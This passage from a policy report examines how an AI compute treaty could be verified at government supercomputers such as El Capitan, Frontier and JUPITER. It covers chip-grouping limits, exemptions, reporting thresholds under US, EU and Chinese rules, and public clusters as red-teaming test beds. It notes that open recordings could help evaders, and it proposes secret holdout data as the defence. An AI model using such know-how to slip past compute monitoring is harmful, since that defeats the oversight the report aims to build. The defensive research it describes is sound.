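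Scher and Thiergart advise governments to keep AI hardware away from sensitive military sites, as do Harack and colleagues. Inspectors learn little from walking past a row of AI servers, but they may learn a lot if they also pass advanced weapons. The United States cannot follow this advice at El Capitan, because the same processors are meant for both warhead simulations and AI.

Another possibility is to limit what a machine can do instead of monitoring its work. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing AI chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and slow ones between them. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. This would suit a commercial data centre better than a weapons laboratory, whose largest simulations also need fast connections across the whole machine.

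If none of these methods is acceptable, a treaty may have to exempt some machines. Harack and colleagues propose a limited number of initial exemptions, which the parties could reduce later. Exempting El Capitan alone would leave enough computing capacity for the trillion-parameter training run every year, with capacity to spare, but the negotiators would at least know the size of the gap they were accepting.

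### Which rules cover these machines

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025, required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also required owners of computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second to report the clusters' location and capacity. Frontier's peak at 16-bit precision is about 1.4 × 10^19, a seventh of that threshold, and El Capitan's is about 4.4 × 10^19. Solstice would exceed the threshold if Argonne built it as announced. Scher and Thiergart recommended a lower threshold and inspections to check the reports.

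The European Union's AI Act requires providers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. JUPITER could complete a run of that size in about three weeks. However, the Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a research institute that uses its model only internally.

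A government laboratory that trained a large model for its own research or defence work would therefore have little to report under these rules.

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The Frontier supercomputer could exceed that limit in less than three days, and the openly trained Swiss model Apertus used about six times that much compute. A single award of 2 million node-hours on Frontier would also exceed the limit, so the verifier would have to consider dishonest users as well as dishonest governments.

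### Public clusters as test sites

Publicly funded supercomputers could supply the measurements this research lacks. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and red teaming, in which experts try to defeat a method before anyone relies on it. An open-science centre would be a good place for both, since it runs real simulations and much of its work is not secret.

Kimpson has already published the recordings from the H200. A centre such as Oak Ridge could publish recordings of whole jobs, including power readings, samples of network traffic, and the name, version and size of each program. Researchers could then measure how quickly a recording goes out of date when scientists change their code, and whether a trusted cluster can repeat part of a turbulent simulation closely enough to confirm it.

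Such a collection could not serve as a ready-made reference for other machines. Kimpson's results show that recordings can match poorly even on the same GPU a few days later, and they may match worse on another type of processor.

Inspectors would also lack the weapons codes. Livermore publishes small stand-ins for some of its physics programs, such as LULESH, but they leave out much of what a full warhead simulation does.

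Open data would also help anyone trying to evade detection. Harack and colleagues recommend designing verification systems in public while keeping the content of some tests secret. A centre could publish most of its recordings and hold back a random tenth, so researchers could test a detector on data that neither they nor an evader had seen.
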